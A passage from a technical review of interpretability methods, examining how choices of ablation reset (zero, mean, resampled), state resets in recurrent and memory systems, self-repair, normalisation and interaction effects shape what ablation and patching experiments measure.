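Resetting a component to its mean activation over $n$ sampled inputs is a resampled reset when $n = 1$, and the value approaches the true mean as $n$ grows. Resampling and mean ablation are therefore two ends of one scale, and a study that reports "mean ablation" without giving $n$ has left out part of the method. Wang and colleagues used about seven sentences per template.

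Some of the variation comes from the order of averaging and dividing, not from the replacement values. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to almost 290%. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first produced substantially higher scores on the real circuit, and that a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

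Their most instructive experiment uses a network whose algorithm is known. Tracr compiles a short program directly into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program reads a string of characters and reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One connection in the network carries a signal from which the program uses only each character's position. Like the constant $b$, position is the same for every input string, so resampling from another string puts back exactly the same information and the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing the signal destroys that information, which makes the connection appear essential.

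The example also exposed an error in how researchers had graded automatic circuit-finding methods. Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit as the connections that matter under zero resets, then tested three methods that use or approximate resampling, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted the two methods that worked on whole components to work on single connections, as the third already did. When they also defined the correct circuit by resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

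They conclude that the reset partly defines the task. Researchers should use zeros if they want the Mary-and-John circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and means if they take that for granted. This seems right for constants such as position, but it is less convincing as a general defence of zero resets. In a large model with normalisation, a zero reset may also pick up components that matter only because the reset disturbs the model, and no sensible definition of the task would include those.

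Li and Janson's results suggest that the size of this disturbance can change how good a circuit appears. For the Mary-and-John task, they searched for the best circuit with as many connections as Wang and colleagues' manual one. Under optimised resets, the best circuit had 29% lower loss than the manual circuit. Under the other resets, circuits with fewer connections than the manual one had 84–85% lower loss. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimised resets, because the manual circuit came from a careful study of the model. Their argument assumes that the manual circuit is about right, but Wang and colleagues found it partly by using resets.

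Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, responded to the problem by standardising the test. Their benchmark for interpretability methods covers four tasks and five models, and pairs every input with a fixed counterfactual input that supplies the replacement values. They prefer these values to noise and constants because each component then takes only values that some input produces. They also accept Miller and colleagues' point about the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to choose the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name. Fixed pairs let researchers compare methods on the same question, but whoever designs the pairs still chooses that question.

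Comparing several resets is a simple precaution when no standard exists. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, an unsigned checklist, recommends running zero and resampled resets alongside the mean, and treats similar damage from all three as ruling out side effects of the mean. That inference is too strong, because all three resets move the component away from its usual value, and the network may be sensitive to any move of that size at that point. In an image classifier, Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found that scrambled changes of the same size did nearly as much damage as mean ablation.

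## Resetting stored state in recurrent and memory systems

Some components carry information from one moment to the next. A recurrent network, for example, keeps a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $y_t$ is the output. Other systems store information in connection strengths that change during a task, in an external memory, or in the part of an answer they have already written. Researchers often clear such a store to test whether the system depends on its past. Premise 1, that the reset removes the component's contribution and adds nothing, is harder to satisfy for stored state than for a single activation, because the system keeps computing from the replacement value for many steps.

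### Why behaviour is not enough

A network's outputs do not reveal whether it is recurrent. If a recurrent network starts from $h_0$ and runs for three steps, its last output is

$$y_3 = g(f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3))$$

An engineer can build this expression as a feedforward network by stacking three copies of $f$. The same construction works for any fixed number of steps, and the "unfolded" network gives the same output as the original on every input sequence up to that length.

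Doerig and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, used this equivalence against theories that tie consciousness to a system's causal structure, such as integrated information theory. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects report and do, and an unfolded system would report and do the same things. They concluded that these theories are either false or untestable. One can reject that conclusion and still accept that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a network with a loop from one without. To find out whether a network has a loop, researchers have to look inside it or intervene on it.

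A state reset cannot distinguish a recurrent network from its unfolded version, because overwriting the layer that holds $h_2$ in the unfolded network changes the output exactly as overwriting the hidden state at step 2 does in the recurrent one. A network that keeps the last three inputs and recomputes its answer from scratch has no $h_2$ to overwrite, so a reset can distinguish it from the other two. A state reset therefore tests whether the past reaches the output through a particular stored variable. To show that a network reuses the same components at every step, a researcher would have to damage $f$ itself, which would affect every step of the recurrent network but only one step of the unfolded one.

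### What clearing a state changes

Setting a hidden state to zero, or to its starting value, does four things at once:

- It erases whatever the state said about earlier inputs.
- It puts the network in a state that it may normally meet only at the start of a sequence.
- It breaks the agreement between this state and other stored variables.
- It restarts the dynamics, so the network may need many steps to settle again.

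Only the loss of content is what the researcher usually wants to measure. A small program shows how far the other effects can mislead. It keeps a running average $s$ and a count $n$ of the inputs so far, both starting at 0:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t, \qquad n_t = n_{t-1} + 1, \qquad y_t = \frac{s_t}{1 - 0.9^{\,n_t}}$$

The division corrects for $s$ starting at 0. After a single input of 10, $s$ is only 1, but $y$ is $1/0.1 = 10$. Now suppose that every input is 10 and that a researcher intervenes after step 50:

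| Intervention after step 50 | Output at step 51 | Output at step 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Clear $s$ | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| Clear $s$ and $n$ | 10 | 10 |
| Swap in $s$ from another run with inputs of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap in $s$ from a run with inputs of 4 | 4.6 | 7.9 |

The program does not need its memory to report a constant input, since clearing both $s$ and $n$ does not harm the output. Clearing $s$ alone ruins the output because $n$ still indicates a long history, so the program no longer corrects for the low starting value. A test that cleared only $s$ would therefore wrongly suggest that the program needs its memory for this task.

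Swapping in a value from another run avoids this problem. The new value is one the program reaches mid-sequence, and it is consistent with the count because both runs have lasted 50 steps. Swapping in the value from the run with inputs of 4 moves the output towards 4, which also shows what the stored variable represents. In a larger system, a researcher may have to swap several stored variables together to keep them consistent. Randomising some directions of the state while keeping the others can then show which part carries the information.

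The researcher can also use a *warm-up* period, letting the system process some inputs after the reset before measuring. In the example, the gap left by clearing $s$ shrinks by 10% per step and falls below 1% of its original size after 44 steps. More generally, if a gap changes by an average factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per step, then $e^{\lambda k}$ of it remains after $k$ steps. In the example, $\lambda = \ln 0.9$, or about −0.105.

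A warm-up removes the disturbance caused by the reset, but it also lets the system rebuild any content that recent inputs supply. An effect that persists after a warm-up is good evidence that the system was using older information. If there is no effect, the system may still use its state all the time but have restored it during the warm-up.

Warm-up has a longer history as a training technique. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski and colleagues, 2019) describes R2D2, a reinforcement learning agent that learned from stored stretches of experience, which could begin in the middle of a game. Starting its recurrent network from zeros there gives it the state it would have at the beginning of a game. The researchers compared this with restoring the hidden state saved during play, and with a "burn-in", in which the network processes the first part of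 a stretch only to build up its state. Starting from zeros distorted the network's value estimates more than starting from saved states, and the distortion shrank later in the stretch but did not vanish. Saved states were also mismatched with the current network, because earlier weights had produced them.

### Clearing a language model's memory

Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, added a recurrent memory to a language model. Each token could attend directly to only the 512 tokens before it, but one layer also kept 512 state vectors, which it updated after every block of 512 tokens. In the version that they tested by clearing the memory, the update was close to a running average:

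$$c_{k+1} = g \odot c_k + (1-g) \odot z_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the state at block $k$, $z_k$ is new material from that block, and $g$ is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that stay constant after training. $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries.

The researchers ran the same trained model through each book twice, once normally and once with the state cleared every 4,096 tokens, or eight blocks. They then compared the probabilities the model gave each actual next token in the two runs. These were identical until the first clearing. After it, the largest differences mostly involved proper names, chapter titles and picture captions. Most mispredicted names had not occurred earlier in the same 4,096-token segment. On the last page of *Another Brownie Book*, after the author's first name, Palmer, the model gave his surname, Cox, a probability of about 95% in the normal run and 0.03% in the cleared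 run.

The differences often clustered near the start of a segment. This could be because the model has not yet read the names again, or because its state is furthest from normal at that point. The surname error is better evidence because it comes at token 24,225, which is about 3,700 tokens and seven state updates after the last clearing, counting segments from the start of the book. Lost content explains such a late error much better than a disturbance that should have faded.

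The study does not show how large the disturbance was. Hutchins and colleagues examined only the tokens with the largest differences, so they would have missed a reset effect that made every prediction slightly worse. Averaging the loss at each distance from the last reset would reveal a general disturbance. Swapping in the state from another book would be even more informative, because the model should then start to predict the other book's characters.

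A null result would also have been useful here, because the researchers found that training sometimes went wrong and produced a model that ignored its recurrent state completely. Clearing such a model's state would change nothing, even though its architecture includes a memory.

### Swapping states in navigation agents

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, came closer to separating the effects of content from those of disturbance. They trained recurrent agents to navigate mazes on a 10 × 10 grid while seeing only the 3 × 3 squares around them. Each agent attempts the same maze repeatedly. Its position resets between attempts but its hidden state does not, so it can remember what it has learned. An agent typically explores for about 250 steps and then settles on a route. As it repeats this route, its hidden state goes round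 a closed loop.

The researchers saved a hidden state from a settled loop and wrote it into an agent at the start of an episode. To find out which part of the state mattered, they also matched hidden states with the agents' routes using canonical correlation analysis, which looks for directions in one set of data that vary together with directions in another. They then randomised either the directions most closely related to the route or all the others, and converted the result back into a hidden state.

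| Hidden state at the start | Most common time to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| Empty memory (cold start) | about 250 steps |
| Saved state | about 50 steps |
| Saved route-related directions, others random | about 50 steps |
| Random route-related directions, others saved | about 250 steps |

These agents normally start with an empty memory, so the 250 steps they take from that state are ordinary exploration, not a reaction to an unfamiliar value. With the saved state, they need about 200 fewer steps. Randomising the directions unrelated to the route causes no visible delay, even though it creates a state that the agent would probably never reach by itself. Disturbance alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the agent takes 250 steps again when the route-related directions are randomised, although it may simply be more sensitive to noise in those directions.

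Replacing the values along the route-related directions with values saved from a different maze would be a stronger test than replacing them with random values. If those directions store a route, the agent should set off along the wrong one. Random values show only that the agent has lost something it needs to move efficiently.

Li and colleagues conclude that the remaining directions are causally irrelevant to the task. This conclusion is too strong, because they randomised the state only once, and their measurements show that the trained agents correct small disturbances. They ran pairs of simulations that differed slightly and tracked the gap $\delta_t$ between them. The average of $\ln(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$, which estimates the $\lambda$ introduced above, was negative for trained agents and positive for networks with random weights. A trained agent may therefore remove random values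 from the other directions before they impair its performance, even if it uses those directions throughout the task. Randomising them again at every step would test this.

### Resetting connection strengths

In some models, part of the memory lies in how strongly the units influence each other. Nakamura and Katori (2026), in *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a PFC-Inspired Reservoir Model*, studied networks of 100 units with fixed random connections. Two stored variables temporarily adjust the strength of each unit's outgoing connections in proportion to $xu$, where $x$ is the unit's remaining resource and $u$ is the fraction of it that the unit uses. Activity lowers $x$ and raises $u$. Only the readout, which converts the units' activity into a choice of move, learns from experience.

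In each trial, the model sees one of eight goals for a second. The goal then disappears, and two seconds later the model makes its first move on a 5 × 5 grid. The researchers trained 100 networks with plasticity and 100 otherwise identical ones without it, and added random noise to the units' activity.

| Condition | Readout | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity, original test | trained with plasticity | 89.2% |
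| Plasticity, test repeated unchanged | same | 88.8% |
| $x$ and $u$ reset once, when the goal disappears | same | 86.0% |
| Connection scaling frozen at its average | same | 7.9% |
| No plasticity | trained without plasticity | 49.5% |
| No plasticity, stronger fixed connections | trained on this version | 36.6% |

The single reset lowers performance by less than 3 percentage points compared with the repeated test. This small drop is weak evidence that the stored connection strengths hardly matter, because the network can rebuild most of what the reset erased well before it makes its first move. For a unit at half its maximum activity, the model's equations reduce any gap in $u$ by 7% every 10 milliseconds, so about 97% of the gap disappears within half a second. The reset also leaves the units' activity unchanged, which still carries information about the goal. Even in networks without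 plasticity, a simple classifier could identify the goal from activity during the delay 98.6% of the time.

The small remaining loss could also have more than one cause. During the delay, plasticity raises the overall strength of the recurrent connections by an average factor of 1.54, on Nakamura and Katori's measure. Resetting $x$ and $u$ briefly removes both this increase and the goal-specific pattern, and creates a mismatch between connection strengths and activity. Swapping in $x$ and $u$ from a trial with a different goal would change the pattern while keeping the overall strength roughly normal.

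Freezing the connection scaling overstates what plasticity contributes. It reduces success to 7.9%, below the 49.5% achieved by networks trained without plasticity, so the absence of plasticity cannot account for the whole drop. The readout was trained on activity shaped by changing connections, and freezing the scaling produces activity it was never trained on. Nakamura and Katori therefore treat the result as an acute lesion and do not claim that a network with frozen scaling could not learn the task. Comparing separately trained networks gives a fairer estimate of plasticity's contribution, about 40 percentage points.

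To test whether plasticity helps simply by making recurrence stronger, the researchers made a version with fixed connections, all multiplied by 1.54, and trained a new readout. It performed worse than the ordinary networks without plasticity, which is good evidence that a constant increase in strength doesn't explain the benefit. The result doesn't show whether connections that strengthened and weakened over the trial in the same way for every goal would help, because both this version and the frozen one remove changes over time as well as differences between goals.

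### A partly written answer as stored state

A *diffusion language model* starts with a fully masked response and fills in the positions over many steps, choosing the order as it goes. Later steps read the positions already filled, so the unfinished text acts as a memory. *The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) examines the standard procedure, in which the model never changes a position once it has filled it.

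They divided each response into a reasoning section and an answer section, and inserted a piece of evidence at step 20 of 32 in most experiments. At step 24 they masked either the answer alone or both sections, and let the model finish. With correct evidence on 150 multiple-choice questions, three models averaged 55.6% accuracy when they rewrote only the answer and 96.7% when they rewrote both sections.

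Rewriting more text might improve answers for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so Liao and Li repeated the comparison with a message stating that the evidence was missing. Subtracting the change seen with that message left a gain of 49.6 points. With false evidence, rewriting both sections reduced accuracy to 8.7%, and the models gave the answer suggested by the false evidence 90.0% of the time. Masking the reasoning makes the models answer according to whatever evidence is present, true or false.

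Results on a further 100 questions, for which the models had to write short answers of their own, varied more between models:

| Correct answers with correct evidence | Dream | LLaDA | iLLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer masked | 65% | 8% | 4% |
| Reasoning and answer masked | 66% | 54% | 67% |
| Restart with the evidence in the prompt | 64% | 57% | 70% |

Masking both sections gives nearly the same result as starting again, as one would expect, since very little of the earlier run is left. Masking only the answer leaves the old reasoning in place, which almost completely prevents LLaDA and iLLaDA from using the new evidence but makes no clear difference to Dream.

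To test whether the content of the reasoning was responsible, Liao and Li swapped reasoning between runs on the same multiple-choice question, keeping the recipient's evidence unchanged and masking its answer. Reasoning from a run with false evidence reduced accuracy under correct evidence from 70.4% to 54.0%. Reasoning from a run with correct evidence raised accuracy under false evidence from 29.1% to 48.2%. A reset that only damaged the model's ability to answer should not improve accuracy under false evidence.

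A swap could also produce both changes by making the model attend less to the current evidence. Liao and Li therefore also inserted the same foreign tokens in shuffled order. The foreign reasoning in its original order moved accuracy an average of 17.8 points towards what the foreign evidence would produce, while the shuffled tokens moved it about 10 points the other way. The effect therefore depends on how the text is organised, not just on the presence of unfamiliar words. As Liao and Li acknowledge, shuffling also makes the text less fluent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of meaning.

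The influence of the old reasoning was also spread across many tokens. On 50 development questions, the researchers ranked the reasoning tokens by how much masking each one changed the probability of the current answer. With correct evidence, accuracy was 46% when they masked only the answer, 70% when they also masked the top 75% of reasoning tokens, and 99% when they masked everything. The maze agents' routes were much easier to isolate, since a selected set of directions restored the full benefit of the saved state.

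### Results that a reset guarantees

Some reset experiments can have only one outcome. Liao and Li used arithmetic problems to compare runs in which the same evidence arrived early or late. When they masked only the answer, the early and late runs gave different answers in 26.7% of pairs. When they masked the reasoning as well, all 300 pairs agreed on every word.

The perfect agreement follows from the design. Let $E$ be the evidence, $R$ the reasoning and $D$ the answer. Masking $R$ and $D$ turns both responses into the same text:

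$$(E, R_{early}, D_{early}) \rightarrow (E, \text{masked}, \text{masked}) \leftarrow (E, R_{late}, D_{late})$$

The models always output the most probable token, so the same starting text had to produce the same result. A model with random weights would also have produced matching results in all 300 pairs. Liao and Li derive this equality, and it is useful mainly for checking that the software masked every position it should have. The 26.7% is a finding about the models, because the design does not determine how much a different history will affect the answers.

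Another of the study's results follows from its procedure. In 395 cases the model filled in its answer before the evidence arrived, and each time the answer was the same whether the evidence was correct, false or missing. The procedure does not allow the model to change a filled position, so the evidence could not have affected the answer.

A useful check is whether an untrained network, or the same design with other parameter values, could have produced a different result. For example, if Li and colleagues had cleared the maze agents' hidden state at the start of every attempt, an agent that always chose the same move in the same situation would have repeated the same hidden states each time. The clearing would then have produced the closed loops. They avoided this by letting the agents keep their hidden states between attempts.

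Repeated inputs can also create loops. In one study, researchers started a trained network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed each copy the same recorded observations repeatedly. Many copies settled into a closed loop, but only some loops produced the actions that would have led to those observations. The researchers kept only these consistent loops for later analysis, since the others existed only because of the repeated inputs.

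The same issue arises with artificial agents that researchers build to test theories of consciousness. Suppose a designer gives an agent a feedback loop that keeps a signal active after its cause has gone:

$$a_{t+1} = 0.9\,a_t + x_t$$

After a single input of 1, the signal is still 0.35 ten steps later. If the designer cuts the loop by changing 0.9 to 0, the signal disappears after one step. This follows from the equation, so running the experiment shows only that the program works as written.

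Phua (2025) and *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* (2026) both test their agents by lesioning mechanisms that the designers had built in. *ReCoN-Ipsundrum* acknowledges that lesioning its loop mainly confirms that the loop was implemented. Such a lesion can be more informative when it affects behaviour that the designer did not specify, such as a learned strategy. Even then, the result concerns only what the loop does in that agent. By the unfolding argument, a version without a loop could behave the same way, so the agent's behaviour cannot show that consciousness requires a loop.

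## How the rest of the network changes the measured effect

Premise 2 is that resetting one component leaves the others working as they normally do. In practice, later components often respond to the change, so the measured effect includes their response. Even when none respond, the values of the other components can determine whether the reset has any effect.

### Necessity and sufficiency in two gates

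For example, two components, A and B, might both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If one network outputs A OR B and another outputs A AND B, both networks output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Intervention | Output of A OR B | Output of A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 in the clean run | stays at 1 | falls to 0 |
| Set A to 1 in the corrupted run | rises to 1 | stays at 0 |
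| Set A and B to 0 in the clean run | falls to 0 | falls to 0 |

The ablation tests necessity with B at 1, and the patch tests sufficiency with B at 0. A is sufficient but not necessary in the OR network, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND network.

Both tests answer these narrow questions correctly, but a null result does not show that A plays no part. Ablation tends to miss components that have substitutes. In the OR network, ablating A and B one at a time would show no effect for either, although the output depends on nothing else. Patching into a corrupted run tends to miss components that work only in combination with others. In the AND network, patching A and B one at a time into the corrupted run would also show no effect for either.

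In the OR network, B stays at 1 after the loss of A, so Premise 2 holds there and the null result comes from simple redundancy. In trained language models, however, researchers have found that ablating one component can change the outputs of some later ones.

### Early evidence of self-repair

The first well-known case was the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues knocked out the Name Mover Heads and classified as backups the heads whose direct effect on the logit difference then exceeded a 2% threshold.

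A component's *direct effect* is what its output adds to a token's logit through the final matrix, with every other component held fixed. Its *total effect*, which ablation measures, also includes the resulting changes in later layers. One would expect ablating an important layer to lower the logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because later layers may also use its output.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced a layer's output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts. They then remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. When they ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of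 the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The two responses have different implications, which McGrath and colleagues bring out with a toy model. A component $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged under either of these rules:

$$f = -x \qquad \text{or} \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

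Under the first rule, another part of the network always cancels $x$, so $x$ has no net effect on the output for ordinary inputs. Under the second, $x$ produces the whole output for ordinary inputs, and a backup takes over only when $x$ is removed. Ablating $x$ gives a null result in both cases, although $x$ contributes to the output only in the second.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single attention heads and general text, using up to a million tokens per model. They measured

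$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another. In the second case, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. An average such as the 70% for Chinchilla therefore cannot be used to correct the result of an individual ablation.

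### The part played by normalisation

Some of this repair happens without any head or MLP layer responding. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. If an ablation changes this factor to $S'$ and no later component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

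A head that supports the likely answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the model amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

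For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. The attention and MLP parts of each layer in this model run in parallel, so only normalisation follows the heads in the last layer. Even there, zeroing a head that supported the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit.

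Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where the head matters most. They describe the figure as a rough indication. They averaged the percentages after clipping each to between 0 and 100, so a token on which rescaling made the loss worse counts as zero instead of lowering the average.

A researcher can remove this part of the effect by freezing normalisation, that is, reusing the clean run's $S$ in the ablated run. The first term of the equation then becomes zero and the second becomes exactly $\Delta DE$. If nothing else is downstream of the head, the measured effect is the head's own output.

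Freezing the normalisation factor also changes what the ablation measures. A model without the head would rescale its residual stream, so an engineer who wants to know how pruning the head would affect the model should let the factor be recomputed. A frozen factor also no longer matches the vector it divides, a mismatch that ordinary inputs never produce. Running the ablation both ways takes little compute, and the difference between the two results is the part of the effect due to normalisation.

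The measured effect also depends on the choice of output measure. In the example above, suppose the rival token has a logit of 12. Amplifying the stream by 2% then adds 0.30 to the correct token's logit but only 0.06 to the difference between the two logits. This artefact therefore usually affects logit differences much less than single logits.

### Spare parts or counterweights

Rushing and Nanda found a mechanism they call anti-erasure in the final MLP layers. Suppose that a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts $0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The neuron still computes the same function, but on a smaller input, and does not take over any of the head's role.

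A few such neurons can account for a lot of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible changed with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens with the strongest repair. The researchers thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

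More recent work offers one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that a single ablation cannot distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that always opposes the ablated component. They therefore changed the component in steps. Four language models judged whether statements were true, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. If such a core neuron has the value $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, the researchers set it to

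$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a(x) - a(x')}{2}$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the clean run, 0 halfway between the two values, and −1 when the neuron takes its partner's value. At each dose they measured how much a later component $r$ supported the correct verdict. A spare part should do little until the core's signal drops below some level and then start to contribute. Instead, most components followed a nearly straight line:

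$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight. It opposes the core in the clean run and opposes it less as the core weakens, which would appear as compensation in an ablation study. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. For the median component, a line fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ to within 9% of the component's range. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

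In this study, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response, compared with the earlier 30%. The two figures are compatible because swapping in a partner's value does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector, and because the verdict score is a difference between logits, which rescaling affects less.

These results are strong evidence that much apparent repair is the release of existing opposition, but weaker evidence that backup components do not exist. The researchers tested one task and chose components whose weights write words like "true" or "wrong", and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 small did not fit the law.

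*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports signs of both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed ten of the model's retrieval heads one after another. These heads copy information from earlier in the text. As they were removed, the copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token that the model is about to repeat, gradually stopped suppressing it, and the net contribution of the backup heads grew. In a second experiment, the researchers blocked only the direct route from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again suppressed less, as counterweights should, but the backup heads did not increase their contribution. The backup heads must therefore respond to something other than the loss of that direct input, perhaps to other components that a full ablation disturbs.

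A simple way to find backup heads is to remove the main heads first and then test the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this to GPT-2 small, ranking 141 heads by how much their importance grows once the three Name Mover Heads are removed. A randomly chosen documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, against 60% when the researchers ranked heads by ablating each one in the intact model. The 94% result is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by their effects after the same knockout. The 60% result is more informative, as evidence that ordinary single ablations reveal these heads poorly.

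Some circuits have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for how four models represent whether something is alive. The researchers removed the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85% of the behaviour, repeated the search on what was left, and found almost nothing that could do the task. They note that the search could have missed a backup spread over very many connections.

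### A learned function or a by-product

It is puzzling that training produces self-repair, because no ordinary input deletes a head. Self-repair may be useful in some way. Wang and colleagues suggested that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards it for not relying on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues consider this disproved, because their Chinchilla model showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout. However, dropout could still have encouraged self-repair in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break components, so networks that tolerate such failures do better.

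Rushing and Nanda discuss another possible function, *iterative inference*, in which each layer corrects the remaining errors in a draft prediction held in the residual stream. If one head fails, later heads can still detect from the stream that its task is unfinished. They supported this idea by giving the backup heads in GPT-2 small the stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read, after which the backups began to move names. They also found heads in GPT-2 medium that contribute less when their input includes their own output. However, heads that perform basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to have backups, which is anecdotal evidence against the idea.

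Repair may instead be a by-product. Normalisation exists to keep activations at a workable scale, and the same arithmetic amplifies the signal that remains after an ablation. Counterweights may likewise be useful on ordinary inputs, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident, and they weaken under ablation only because their input has shrunk.

A claim about normal organisation depends less on where a response comes from than on whether it also occurs on ordinary inputs. The counterweights meet this condition because doses between 1 and −1 keep the core neuron within the range that real statements produce. The amplification that follows a zero reset may not, since ordinary text may never shorten the stream in that way.

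The meaning of an ablation score also depends on which of the two mechanisms is present. If another component always cancels 70% of a head's contribution, the small drop under ablation is the head's net effect on ordinary inputs. But if another component compensates only after the ablation, the same small drop seriously understates what the head does.

### Interaction effects in patching

Patching has the same dependence on other components, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive how it enters the numbers. They use causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides a total effect among the routes it takes. Write $Y(a)$ for the output in the clean run and $Y(a')$ for the output in the corrupted run. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the output on the clean input with component $M$ at its corrupted value, and $Y(a', M(a))$ is the reverse. Then

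$$NIE = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$PIE = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

$$INT = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

The *natural indirect effect* (NIE) is the drop caused by putting a corrupted value into the clean run. The *pure indirect effect* (PIE) is the gain from putting a clean value into the corrupted run. Adding up the terms gives

$$NIE = PIE + INT$$

where INT is the *interaction effect*, the part of the component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network. In the OR network, A has a PIE of 1 and an INT of −1, so its NIE is 0. In the AND network the PIE is 0, the INT is 1 and the NIE is 1.

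The identity is simple algebra. The important question is how large the interaction is in real models. Nearly every component of a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries information around it. If later layers simply added the component's contribution $m$ to the bypass's contribution $b$, there would be no interaction. If they multiplied the two, so that $Y = mb$, the interaction would be $\delta_m\delta_b$, the product of the changes in each between the two runs. The general formula is

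$$INT = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are the changes in the component and its bypass, and $\bar H$ is an average of the output's second derivatives, which measure how far later layers depart from simple addition.

Interaction therefore tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. To see how much it matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by NIE and by PIE. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the Mary-and-John task with three-name sentences as the corrupted input, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

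In GPT-2 small, how important a head appears can depend on whether it is restored in the corrupted run or corrupted in the clean run. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, restoring Name Mover Head 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294, ranking it twelfth. The interaction was −2.281. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the top 26 by the effect of corrupting them (NIE), but only one does by the effect of restoring it (PIE), because restoring one has almost no effect while the heads that use its signal are still processing a sentence without a repeated name.

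NIE measures a component's effect in the clean run, and PIE measures it in the corrupted run. Both are accurate as long as the researcher reports which run served as the background, but neither is the component's true importance with the error removed.

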